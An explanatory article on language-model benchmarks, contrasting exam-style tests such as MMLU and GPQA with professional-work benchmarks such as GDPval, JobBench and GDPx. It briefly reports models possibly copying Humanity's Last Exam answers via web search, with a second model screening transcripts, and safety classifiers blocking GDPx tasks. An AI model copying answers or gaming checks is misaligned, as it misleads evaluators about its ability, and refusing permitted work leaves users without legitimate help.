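# Benchmarks of professional work for language models, and how they differ from academic tests

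## What academic question tests measure and where they stop

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, and for years most of the tasks were exam questions. An academic test is a benchmark made of such questions, each with one known answer. Since 2024, AI developers and data companies have added professional benchmarks, whose tasks are based on the paid work of an occupation, such as drafting a contract or preparing a tax return. OpenAI's GDPval, for instance, covers 44 occupations.

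Two complaints about academic tests prompted the shift toward benchmarks of professional work. The best models now answer nearly every question on the standard tests, so the scores no longer separate them. Exam questions, however hard, also don't require anyone to produce a finished piece of work. Writing harder questions can address the first complaint for a while, but not the second.

### How MMLU and GPQA work

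*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, the best-known academic test. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics and US history to law and accounting. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination, exercises from undergraduate courses, and quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press books. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

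The researcher gives the model a line naming the subject, up to five solved examples and then a new question that ends with "Answer:". The model's answer is the letter from A to D to which it assigns the highest probability, and the score is calculated mechanically as the share of answers that match the key. In one law question, an encyclopaedia salesman drives past a hermit's no-trespassing sign and is injured by a buried explosive. The question asks whether he can recover damages, and each option pairs a yes or a no with a legal reason.

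A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks under stated conditions, and MMLU has two of very different quality. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The expert figure of 89.8% is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used the 95th percentile of real test-takers for exams that had published one, and made what they call an educated guess for the rest. GPT-3, the largest model they tried, scored 43.9%. They considered testing free writing but decided against it because it was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard measure. So the multiple-choice format was partly a way to avoid a grading problem that the makers of professional benchmarks have since had to address.

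David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, it has 448 four-option questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. "Google-proof" means that skilled non-experts should fail even with a search engine. Such non-experts spent more than 30 minutes per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released.

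In a post on an NYU website, a member of the GPQA team described how the questions were checked. An expert wrote a question, a second expert in the same field tried to answer it, the writer revised it once, and another expert tried the revised version. Three non-experts also attempted it. Across all the questions collected, the experts agreed with the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the disagreements, the expert later explained their own mistake, and counting those cases as agreement raises the figure to 74%.

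Most published scores refer to GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The team kept a question for Diamond only if most of the non-experts failed it and either both experts answered it correctly or one did and the other made a demonstrable mistake. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a testing company's results page, lists the experts' 65% beside Diamond scores. But the 65% comes from the larger collection, before the team removed the questions on which experts disagreed, so a model that scores 70% on Diamond has not necessarily beaten the experts.

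A typical GPQA question is a few lines long. One gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and four possible energy differences between them, and the solver must pick the one large enough to tell the states apart. The solver needs to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, and then do a line or two of arithmetic.

### Wrong keys and leaked questions

Some MMLU questions are flawed, and some of its answer keys are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 5,700 questions, 100 from each subject. They estimate that 6.49% of the questions in the whole test contain an error. These errors include unclear questions, garbled options, questions with no correct option or more than one, and keys that give the wrong letter. Some errors came from careless copying. In college chemistry, software had split long questions so that the last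 part of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. In formal logic, one formula is marked correct in the key while an equivalent one is marked wrong.

The errors are concentrated in certain subjects. In virology, the experts found errors in 57% of the questions they checked, enough to change the ranking of models substantially. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 57% on all the virology questions and ranked 16th. On the sound questions alone, it scored 93% and tied for first among the ten models that Gema and colleagues compared. An average over 57 subjects hides most of this effect, but a buyer who used the virology score to choose a model for a laboratory would have been badly misled.

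Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. MMLU is exposed to it because its questions came from public web pages, and developers train their models on much of the public web. Gema and colleagues found possible signs of contamination in professional law and formal logic, where some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. A model that works out the correct answer should do worse where the answer key is wrong, so this result suggests that those models had memorised the key.

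The hint is not proof, because some of the faulty questions are merely unclear and their answer keys may still be right. The GPQA team member writing at NYU adds that mistakes can also be predictable. One GPQA physics question contained a wrong phrase and a wrong formula, yet a physicist could still tell which option the writer had in mind. A strong model can do the same without having seen the question before.

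The usual defence against contamination is a held-out set of tasks, kept private so that nobody can train a model on them. MMLU published its test questions. GPQA did too, but asks people not to repost them online.

### When the best scores reach the ceiling

A test is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires the top models' scores to be both statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. If the top scores are close together but low, the paper calls this stagnation, because a new kind of model may still pull ahead.

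Their index compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance alone could produce:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference, which measures how much that difference would vary across new sets of similar questions. An index near 1 means that the gap between the scores is too small to distinguish from this random variation. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of 0.7 or more.

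For example, Vals AI, another testing company, lists 138 models on its *GPQA Diamond* results page as of September 1, 2026. The best model scored 95.45% and the fifth-best 93.94%, a gap of about three of the test's 198 questions. Applying the formula to these scores gives an index of 0.97. This value is only a rough guide, because Akhtar and colleagues replace the question count with its square root to keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating their comparison, which inflates the estimated noise for every benchmark. With the full 198 questions, the index is 0.64. The gap is well inside the margin of error in both calculations, and Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models.

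The highest score on record is 96.3%, which Artificial Analysis reported for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in October 2026. That leaves about seven questions wrong, and it is hard to know whether the model or the question writers made the mistakes. The NYU post estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in GPQA Diamond are sound, probably towards the top of that range. It concludes that once a model's score exceeds the share of sound questions, further gains mostly show that it has become better at guessing the question writers' errors.

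MMLU reached this stage earlier. OpenAI's o1 scored above 90% in 2024, higher than the estimate for experts, and because roughly one in fifteen questions is faulty, scores have little room left to rise. Artificial Analysis now lists MMLU-Pro, a successor with ten options per question, instead of the original.

Older tests tend to be more saturated, though in the study by Akhtar and colleagues the raw trend was modest and could be due to chance. Two of the study's other findings are relevant to professional benchmarks. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones, so changing the format does not by itself delay saturation. Private tests were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 tests were private, too few to support a firm conclusion.

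### Harder questions in the same format

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to restore the difficulty that earlier academic tests had lost while keeping the rest of their design. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Each has a single checkable answer, which is a multiple-choice option, a short phrase or a number. The organisers first tested every submitted question on the leading models of the day and discarded those the models could answer, and human reviewers then checked the rest. The team also held back a separate set of questions to detect models that had memorised the public ones.

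Among the models tested on the full set, o1 scored highest, at 8.0%. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, which were tested only on the questions without images, scored 8.5% and 13.4%. The filter guaranteed low initial scores by removing questions that models at the time answered correctly, so the later gains are more informative. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, 66 points above o1's score less than two years earlier. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) had already recorded a gain of 30 points in one year.

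The two scores are not fully comparable, because Fable 5.2 could use tools and o1 worked from memory. Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with web search and code, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of the results in Anthropic's model card. Tools therefore account for some of the rise, but probably not most of it.

Web search also reintroduces contamination, because a model can look up the answers during the test. Anthropic blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the transcripts for signs of copying, and marked confirmed cases wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 was also the automated grader, meaning a language model that grades another model's answers. It compared each answer with the key, which is easy when both are one line long.

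A high score on Phan and colleagues' test would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers. They warn that it would not by itself show that a model can do research independently.

### What the format does well and what it leaves out

One good reason academic tests remain in use is that they cost little to run. At the token counts and prices that Vals AI lists, running its top-ranked model through all 198 GPQA Diamond questions costs about $18. A short piece of code then searches each reply for the phrase "answer is" and a letter, so nobody has to judge the replies. Building GPQA cost about $120,000, according to an account from NYU, and took roughly two hours of paid expert time per question. The team paid that cost once, and others have used the test since.

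Outsiders can also repeat the measurement. Epoch AI, a research organisation, ran GPQA itself and compared its results with the scores developers had announced. It got 84.5% for GPT-5, where OpenAI had claimed 85.7%, and 87.0% for Grok 4, where xAI had claimed 87.5%. For the top models, the differences were all small enough to be explained by chance. A saturated test can still help someone choosing among small, cheap models, because scores on the Vals AI list range from 27% to 95%.

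Comparing academic test questions with a job shows the limits of the format. *DAYJOB*, from Surge AI, a company that sells training and test data to AI developers, includes a benchmark of tax work. The models run as agents, meaning they work in steps, using files and software, until they finish.

| | MMLU law question | GPQA physics question | Tax assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material | A short story with every relevant fact | A few lines with every relevant number | A client's records |
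| Request | Pick one of four options | Pick one of four options | Find what the client may have overlooked and do the tax work |
| Result | One letter | One letter | Finished tax work |
| Grading | Match with the key | Match with the key | A checklist for the task |

A lawyer who took on the injured salesman's case would get a folder of photographs, hospital bills and a police report, rather than two paragraphs of facts. Some of the material would be irrelevant and some contradictory, and she would have to work out which pages matter. The request would also be vague, perhaps only "can we get anything out of this man?" She would need to know which state the driveway was in. MMLU's law questions, as Gema and colleagues point out, assume American law without saying so, and they do not clearly separate jurisdictions.

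The finished product that a professional task calls for, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a slide deck, is its deliverable. Two good lawyers might write different letters for the same task, and both might be acceptable, so an answer key can't list the right answer in advance. Many professional benchmarks instead use a rubric, a list of criteria for one task, each of which an answer either meets or does not. The grader, which is often automated, must decide whether a long document meets each criterion, and this is much harder than checking a multiple-choice answer.

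The scores also look very different. GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting got 96.1% on GPQA Diamond in Artificial Analysis's tests. On the tax work it passed 4.8% of attempts, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8%. These scores aren't directly comparable, because GPQA gives credit for each question separately, while Surge AI passes an attempt only if it reaches 95% on the rubric. A tax file that was 90% right would fail. Surge AI also stands to gain from showing that models still fail at such work.

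## Choosing which jobs and tasks to test

Anyone building a professional benchmark must first decide which work its score should represent. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists many thousands of work tasks, and a benchmark can test only a small sample of them. Some benchmark makers choose work by the size of the industry, and others by pay, by what workers would like to hand over to AI, or by where they expect AI to earn the most money.

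Without such a rule, builders tend to test whatever is easy to grade. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) matched tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to O\*NET's categories. Programming and mathematics dominated, though computer and mathematical occupations employ only 7.6% of US workers. The paper estimates that 88% of management work is digital, yet management accounted for only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. Legal work accounted for 0.3%. The paper attributes the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify and a computer can check the results.

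### How GDPval arrived at 44 occupations

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) chose jobs by first selecting every sector that contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine sectors qualified, from real estate (13.8%) and government (11.3%) down to information (5.4%), and together they produce about three quarters of GDP. Construction, transport and agriculture fell below the threshold.

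The team then assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it, which produced some odd groupings. General and operations managers, who work in every industry, count as retail trade, and supervisors of office staff count as health care. To interpret GDPval's results by sector, readers need to know which occupations each sector includes.

Within each sector, the team ranked occupations by total wages, meaning the number of workers multiplied by their average pay, and kept the top five that were mainly digital. To decide what counted as mainly digital, they gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, each O\*NET task along with the name of the occupation, and it labelled the task digital or non-digital. They weighted the tasks by O\*NET's ratings of how often workers do each one, how important it is and how relevant it is to the job:

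digital share = Σ aₜdₜ / Σ aₜ, where aₜ = (frequency/7 + importance/5 + relevance/100) / 3

Here dₜ is 1 if the task is digital and 0 otherwise, and 7, 5 and 100 are the maximums of the three ratings. An occupation qualifies if its digital share is at least 60%.

Suppose an occupation has two tasks, a digital one with ratings of 6, 4 and 90 and a manual one with ratings of 2, 3 and 50. Their weights are 0.85 and 0.46, so the digital share is 65% and the occupation qualifies. If both tasks counted equally, the digital share would be 50% and the occupation would not qualify.

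O\*NET had no usable ratings for 32 occupations, so the team counted tasks instead. These occupations included software developers, project management specialists and financial analysts, all of which made the final list.

Patwardhan and colleagues checked the labels against an established economic measure of what jobs involve. As expected, occupations with a high digital share scored high on non-routine mental work and low on manual work. This supports the labels overall, but the results for individual occupations can still look strange. For example, registered nurses qualified, so the method must class at least 60% of a nurse's weighted tasks as digital, which seems high for a job with so much bedside care.

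GDPval covers 44 occupations, with five from each of eight sectors and four from a ninth. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total, but earnings vary widely by sector and occupation. The five real estate occupations account for about $62 billion and the five in professional services for about $741 billion, although real estate makes up more of GDP. General and operations managers earn $477 billion in total, while concierges earn $1.8 billion. Both occupations have five tasks in the open subset, the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, so an average over that subset gives concierges' work the same weight as general managers' work.

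### Covering activities and covering tasks

According to Patwardhan and colleagues, GDPval covers most of the O\*NET work activities for its occupations. A work activity is a broad category, such as getting information or working with computers, and O\*NET has 41 of them for the whole economy. A task is much more specific. One of an accountant's tasks, for example, is to prepare adjusting journal entries. The open subset's coverage depends heavily on which of these one counts:

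| O\*NET category | Total given | In GDPval's open subset | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 35 | 25 | 71% |
| Work activities | 41 | 26 | 63% |
| Tasks | 1,470 | 208 | 14% |

Patwardhan and colleagues give 1,470 as the total number of tasks in O\*NET, but *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full database has 18,796 task statements. The smaller number is probably the total for the 44 occupations alone. If so, the average occupation has about 33 listed tasks, and the open subset covers about five of them. The full set of 1,320 tasks presumably covers more.

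Claiming to cover work activities is weaker than claiming to cover work domains, because nearly every office job shares the same activities. A nurse writing a handover note and an auditor testing a sample of invoices are both getting information, but a model's success at one is little evidence that it can do the other. A benchmark could cover that activity with a single accounting task and still not test anything specific to nursing. Wang and colleagues found that the 43 benchmarks in their collection together covered 85.4% of work activities but only 56.5% of work domains, since one task can draw on several general activities but belongs to a single field.

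Still, no other benchmark in that comparison covered more domains or activities than GDPval. Wang and colleagues put its activity coverage at 58.5%, close to OpenAI's own figure of 63%, even though they used a language model for the matching and OpenAI had its experts classify the tasks.

### Pay, delegation and expected revenue

Mercor, a company that recruits experts to produce data for AI developers, chose far fewer jobs for APEX, the AI Productivity Index, which covers only four well-paid ones: investment banker, management consultant, corporate lawyer and primary care doctor. GDPval ranks jobs by total wages, so it also includes large groups with modest pay, such as customer service representatives, who together earn $124 billion a year. Choosing by pay per person favours jobs in which an hour saved is worth the most. Covering only four jobs also lets the makers of APEX write many tasks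 for each, which is useful to a law firm or a bank, but the scores are of little use to anyone outside those professions.

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, object to choosing jobs and tasks by economic value. They argue that this treats workers as labour to replace, and that a benchmark should test the duties people would like to give away. They started with Workbank, a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the O\*NET duties of their own jobs from 1 to 5 for how much they wanted AI to take them over. They kept occupations with an average above 3, ranked them by total wages and chose 35. Within these, they kept only duties that also scored above 3 and that a model could do and a grader could check in digital form. Annotators turned these duties into 130 tasks.

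Reporters, for instance, most wanted to hand over the work of checking facts against books, files and public records. In the matching JobBench task, the model compares several years of water-quality data with federal guidance, identifies the communities at high risk and gathers material for a story. Li and colleagues contrast this with a GDPval task in which the model edits an article using sources supplied with the task. The contrast is fair for those two tasks, but the full GDPval set has at least 30 tasks for each occupation, so one task can't represent the rest.

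JobBench also departs less from economic selection than it suggests, because total wages helped determine which occupations it included. The survey had more influence on the choice of duties within each job. Even there, people may most want to be rid of the dull parts of their work, which are not necessarily the parts clients pay for.

GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% on GDPval, counting ties with the professional as successes, and 38.9% on the harder half of JobBench. Much of the difficulty of JobBench's harder half comes from how Li and colleagues built the tasks rather than which jobs they chose. Scores were 26 to 31 points higher on the easier half, where the tasks cover the same occupations but need no web search and contain fewer conflicting files. The two benchmarks also have different scoring rules, so the gap between them does not show that models fail specifically at the work people want to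 hand over.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, launched GDPx in November 2026 with the opposite complaint, that selection by GDP share pays too little attention to where the money will be. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mostly from sectors where the most capable models earn back their cost. They therefore consider it a mistake to build a general benchmark from GDP shares or O\*NET. Their 206 tasks cover 11 domains:

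- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering and cybersecurity
- biology
- finance, quantitative trading and law
- recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that help to build better AI
- alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended

Fourteen specialist companies helped make GDPx's tasks, and each domain has equal weight in the final score. GDPx deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. According to GDPval's figures, government and real estate together produce a quarter of US GDP.

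Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 12.0%, according to the benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) soon reported higher scores in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, with 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 26 and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

In finance and law, nearly every model scored zero at launch. Because all domains have equal weight, these two lower every model's total without helping to rank the models. A bank or law firm also can't use its own domain's scores to choose between models. The November 26 update added a second leaderboard that gives partial credit in both domains.

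Safety classifiers, programs that block requests they flag as dangerous, also affect the ranking. They sometimes stop a model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, which together make up 27% of the score. Kan and colleagues say this lowered the total scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they published another ranking without the three domains. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored highest among available models in cybersecurity. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to its weaker classifiers.

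They see a case for either ranking. A security team can't use a model that refuses its requests, so a zero fairly reflects what the team would get. But a zero is misleading as a measure of ability, because a blocked model may well have had the skill. Readers comparing GDPx totals need to know whether the totals measure what users would get or what the models are able to do.

### The dispute over representativeness

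Both OpenAI and SemiAnalysis call their tasks representative. OpenAI's evidence is strongest for individual tasks. Professionals in each occupation rated how typical the tasks were of their work, and the average rating in the open subset was 4.5 out of 5. The average score across tasks may still not represent the economy, because GDPval has the same number of tasks for each occupation, regardless of how many people work in it or what they earn. A reader could estimate a figure for the economy by weighting each occupation's results by its wages, but the estimate would be rough because only five tasks per occupation are published.

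The core of the SemiAnalysis argument is sound. Kan and colleagues point out that many everyday tasks don't justify the price of the most expensive models, so tests of those tasks show little about what a new top model adds. But the argument also relies on a forecast of where AI revenue will concentrate, and GDPx doesn't follow that forecast closely. It gives materials science the same weight as software engineering, and it includes alignment, which is not an obvious source of revenue.

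Selecting tasks for difficulty is a bigger problem for the claim. Kan and colleagues describe needing specialists to make finance or cybersecurity tasks that the leading models solve less than 20% of the time. This is sensible for a test meant to stay useful as models improve, and Humanity's Last Exam filtered its questions for a similar reason. However, tasks chosen this way are not a fair sample of what bankers or security analysts do all week. A score of 12% on them does not mean that models can do 12% of the work in those fields, and the same models may be able to do most of the routine part.

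*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) screened the US government's list of 867 detailed occupations for work that people do on a computer, which left 117 occupation codes. It then added newer kinds of digital work that are missing from the official classification, last revised in 2018. This addresses the complaint that O\*NET is out of date, but Kan and colleagues object to spreading tasks across the economy at all. They name the benchmark alongside GDPval as one that chose its domains wrongly.

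The best choice of jobs to test depends on what the score is for. GDPx would not help a property company decide whether to buy AI tools for its managers and leasing staff. GDPval is little help to an investor who wants to know whether this month's models are better at chip design than last month's, because its closest tasks are those of mechanical engineers and software developers.

### What all of these benchmarks leave out

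All of these benchmarks test only work that a model can do on a computer. GDPval's 60% threshold allows up to 40% of an occupation's weighted work to be non-digital, and it doesn't test that part. GDPval includes pharmacists, nurses and police supervisors, but tests only their desk work. JobBench leaves out physical work too, along with live collaboration and long-running projects inside an organisation.

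Almost no benchmarks of professional work test conversation. Wang and colleagues found that most jobs involve dealing with other people, while agent benchmarks concentrate on getting information and working with computers. A few specialised benchmarks in their collection simulate social situations or physical work, but the large professional ones require the model to produce files. GDPval, for example, has no tasks in which a model must calm an angry tenant or find out what a client really wants.

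Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or personal data. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people seldom write down. For example, a property manager may know which plumber will come out on a Sunday. The other two exclusions are practical, since a benchmark maker can't give every tester a hospital's records system or a bank's customer files, but hospital and bank staff spend much of their day working in those systems.

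These gaps probably make the models look more capable of the jobs than they are, because the remaining tasks can be described completely in a prompt and a folder of files, which suits a language model better than the rest of the job does. The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this selection by using freelance projects that clients had paid for as whole pieces of work, though it too covers only remote work. Li and colleagues warn against using JobBench to decide whether an AI system can replace workers.

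### From a task to a claim about an occupation

A benchmark that lists compliance officers among its occupations has tested only a few of the tasks that compliance officers do. To keep claims in line with what was tested, Hua and colleagues propose that benchmark makers report four facts about each task: the kind of work it represents, the conditions under which the model does it, what the work must provide for the next person, and which part of that the score checks.

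They used clustering and human review to sort O\*NET's task statements by kind of work into 18 activities that recur across occupations, such as analysis, inspection, record-keeping and advising. Each activity is broader than a task but narrower than a job. The boundaries are not sharp, and the researchers who independently classified three example tasks did not always choose the same label.

One of those examples is a GDPval compliance task. The model plays a federal grant manager and must produce a tool for assessing applicants' risk. The prompt cites the relevant federal regulation but includes no documents. Hua and colleagues classify the work as design. Using the tool on real applicants would count as inspection, and filing the results would count as record-keeping, but the task ends when the model submits the tool.

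The public rubric for this task covers presentation, topics and citations, but not whether the tool works for all types of applicant, which the prompt requires. Hua and colleagues call such an omission an evaluation gap, and the test's maker can fix it by adding a criterion. The rubric also doesn't cover whether anyone could approve the tool and store it in the agency's records. Because the prompt doesn't require this, Hua and colleagues treat the omission as a limit on what can be concluded from the score rather than a fault in the test.

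In a wider audit, Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, Mercor's separate benchmark of software engineering, and found that in 13 of them the model could get some of the content wrong and still pass. In one task, the model writes a script to upload a file of user records. Hua and colleagues altered the reference script so that it uploaded five invented users, and it passed all six tests. The tests checked that the script had run and put a file in the right place, but not that the records were correct.

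A good result on the grant task therefore supports a claim about one document, produced under the stated conditions. Claiming that a model is good at design work in compliance would require many such tasks, from different agencies and with different starting materials. A claim about compliance officers would also require tasks in inspection, record-keeping and the job's other activities. GDPval's open subset has only five tasks for the whole occupation. Hua and colleagues want claims that AI will displace workers to be supported by evidence from occupations and workplaces themselves.

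## Grading against a professional's own work: GDPval

A memo or slide deck has no answer key, so GDPval grades a model's work against a professional's. For each task, the model and an expert in the occupation each produce a deliverable, and other experts in the same occupation compare the two without being told who made which. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's deliverable. OpenAI's headline figures also count ties as successes.

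### How experts write the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited experts with at least four years of experience in their occupation, and an average of 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and only about one in ten did. Most of the experts lived in the United States, Britain or Canada. Each occupation had at least five experts, so that its tasks would not reflect only one person's habits.

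An expert turns work from their own career into a request and attaches any reference files a colleague would need. About two thirds of the tasks come with at least one file. The expert also supplies a finished deliverable, which is later compared with the model's. In an example that Patwardhan and colleagues showed at a conference, the model takes the role of a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii, where new members can stay on the property while they buy or build a home. The concierge team needs a PDF that explains how to book those stays. It must include screenshots and the club's branding and work both in print and on screen. Two Word files contain the steps and the screenshots.

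Every expert first wrote a practice task and revised it until a reviewer approved it. For the real tasks, OpenAI's models screened each submission for obvious problems, such as a task that would take only five minutes, though the experts could ignore the models' feedback. A general reviewer then checked the task against the project's rules. A reviewer from the expert's occupation judged whether the task was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the material supplied. Another expert requested changes until the task was good enough. Each task had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

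For the open subset, OpenAI published the requests and reference files. A typical task is about half a day's work, but a few very long ones pull up the averages:

| | Open subset | Full set |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 220 | 1,320 |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Average time | 9.5 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Longest task | 100 hours | 605 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $147 |
| Average value | $398 | $391 |
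| Highest value | $4,114 | $32,029 |

The experts estimated the times themselves, and reviewers checked the estimates. A task's value is its time multiplied by the median hourly wage in the occupation. This measures the cost of the labour, which may be far from what a client would pay or what the result is worth to a business.

### How graders choose a winner

The grader reads the request and the reference files, opens the unlabelled deliverables, ranks them and writes down the reasons. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. For the published results, each model attempted each of the 220 open tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work. OpenAI also offers an automated grader for the open tasks, but Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for human experts, whom they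 still recommend.

When graders compare two finished deliverables, nobody has to predict everything a good answer might contain, and graders can consider structure, tone and relevance as well as correctness. But a win only means that one deliverable was better than the other, so a poor one can still win or tie if the other is also poor.

The professional who produced each deliverable also wrote the request, and so knew what the client wanted better than a colleague reading it for the first time would. This probably makes the deliverable harder to beat than one by a typical member of the occupation.

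OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as wins. If a model wins 30% of its comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50%, the figure is 50%, even though graders preferred the professional's work far more often than the model's. Counting each tie as half a win would give 40%. The conference poster marks 50% as the parity line, which is generous to the models.

### What the 2025 results showed

OpenAI tested seven models in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models had improved quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. The strongest models came close to the professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model had a low win rate. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

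To find out why models lost, Patwardhan and colleagues used a language model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of error. The table gives each type as a share of all the deliverables from a model:

| Error | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing deliverable | 1.8% | 1.4% | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| Missing content | 3.8% | 5.4% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
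| Missing visuals | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 3.4% |
| Wrong format | 0.6% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Unusable file | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Broken formatting | 2.6% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 8.2% |

Failures to follow instructions were the most common problem. Gemini and Grok often left out promised files or didn't use the reference data. Factual errors look rare, but the table counts only the errors that graders noticed and gave as a reason. It also leaves most of the losses unexplained. GPT-5's errors add up to 18% of its deliverables, but it failed to beat the professional in 61% of comparisons. In many of the remaining cases, the professional's version may have been better even though the model's had no particular mistake.

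Patwardhan and colleagues reworded these findings between the first version of the paper, from October 2025, and the version presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. They first wrote that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half" of the tasks, then changed this to "just under half", which fits the 47.6%. In the first version they credited GPT-5 with accuracy, including correct calculations, and in the later one with following instructions. They also removed a statement that GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors; in the table above, Grok has more factual errors than Claude. The main scores and cost figures are the same in both versions.

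A model's deliverable can lose to a professional's and still be usable. Other experts re-examined the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost and rated how bad they were. Nearly half of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the work even though the professional's was stronger. About 29% were "bad" or "catastrophic", including roughly 3% for "catastrophic", which covers things like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's version.

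### Whether graders reward appearance

The comparisons were only partly blind. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. A grader who noticed such signs could tell which deliverable a model had produced. This could bias the grades for or against the models, since some professionals are impressed by AI and others distrust it. Asking graders to guess who or what made each file would show how well the blinding worked.

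Formatting may also have influenced the choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* gives Claude win rates of 46% for PDFs, 45% for Excel files and 48% for PowerPoint presentations, all much higher than for plain text. The article suggests that neat layout helped Claude win even where the content was no better. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Claude may instead have been better at the work that calls for these file types.

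An experiment with GPT-5 gives more direct evidence. OpenAI added general instructions telling the model to convert every page of its work to an image, look for text that was cut off or overlapping, and fix what it found. The model then inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. The win rate rose by five percentage points, with no change to the underlying model.

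Formatting probably accounts for much of that gain, but not necessarily all of it. The new instructions also told GPT-5 to check its work against the request, and OpenAI improved the setup in other ways, such as by having GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts.

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, find that when questions have known answers, model rankings from head-to-head comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy. Judges who reward style therefore need not put the models in the wrong order. But GDPval's main claim is about how models compare with people, and its deliverables have no known answers to check against. A bias that affects all the models alike could preserve their order but still make each one look closer to the professionals than it is.

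Graders are right to give some weight to appearance. A client would send back a presentation with text running off the slides, however good the analysis. The worry is that graders will miss a wrong assumption in a polished spreadsheet. Experts who spend an hour on the work can catch such an error more easily than people casting a quick vote, but readers can't tell from the published error counts how often graders missed one.

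### What happens when the request is vague

GDPval's requests are unusually complete. In one example, published on Artificial Analysis' results page *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a technician must draw a stage plan for a touring band. The request lists each musician's microphones and monitors, places the drummer's speaker "at about the 10 o'clock position", and specifies the direction for numbering the speakers.

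Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this detail helps by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and what the finished document should look like. GPT-5's win rate, as judged by expert graders, fell on these versions, and the model had particular trouble working out the missing context.

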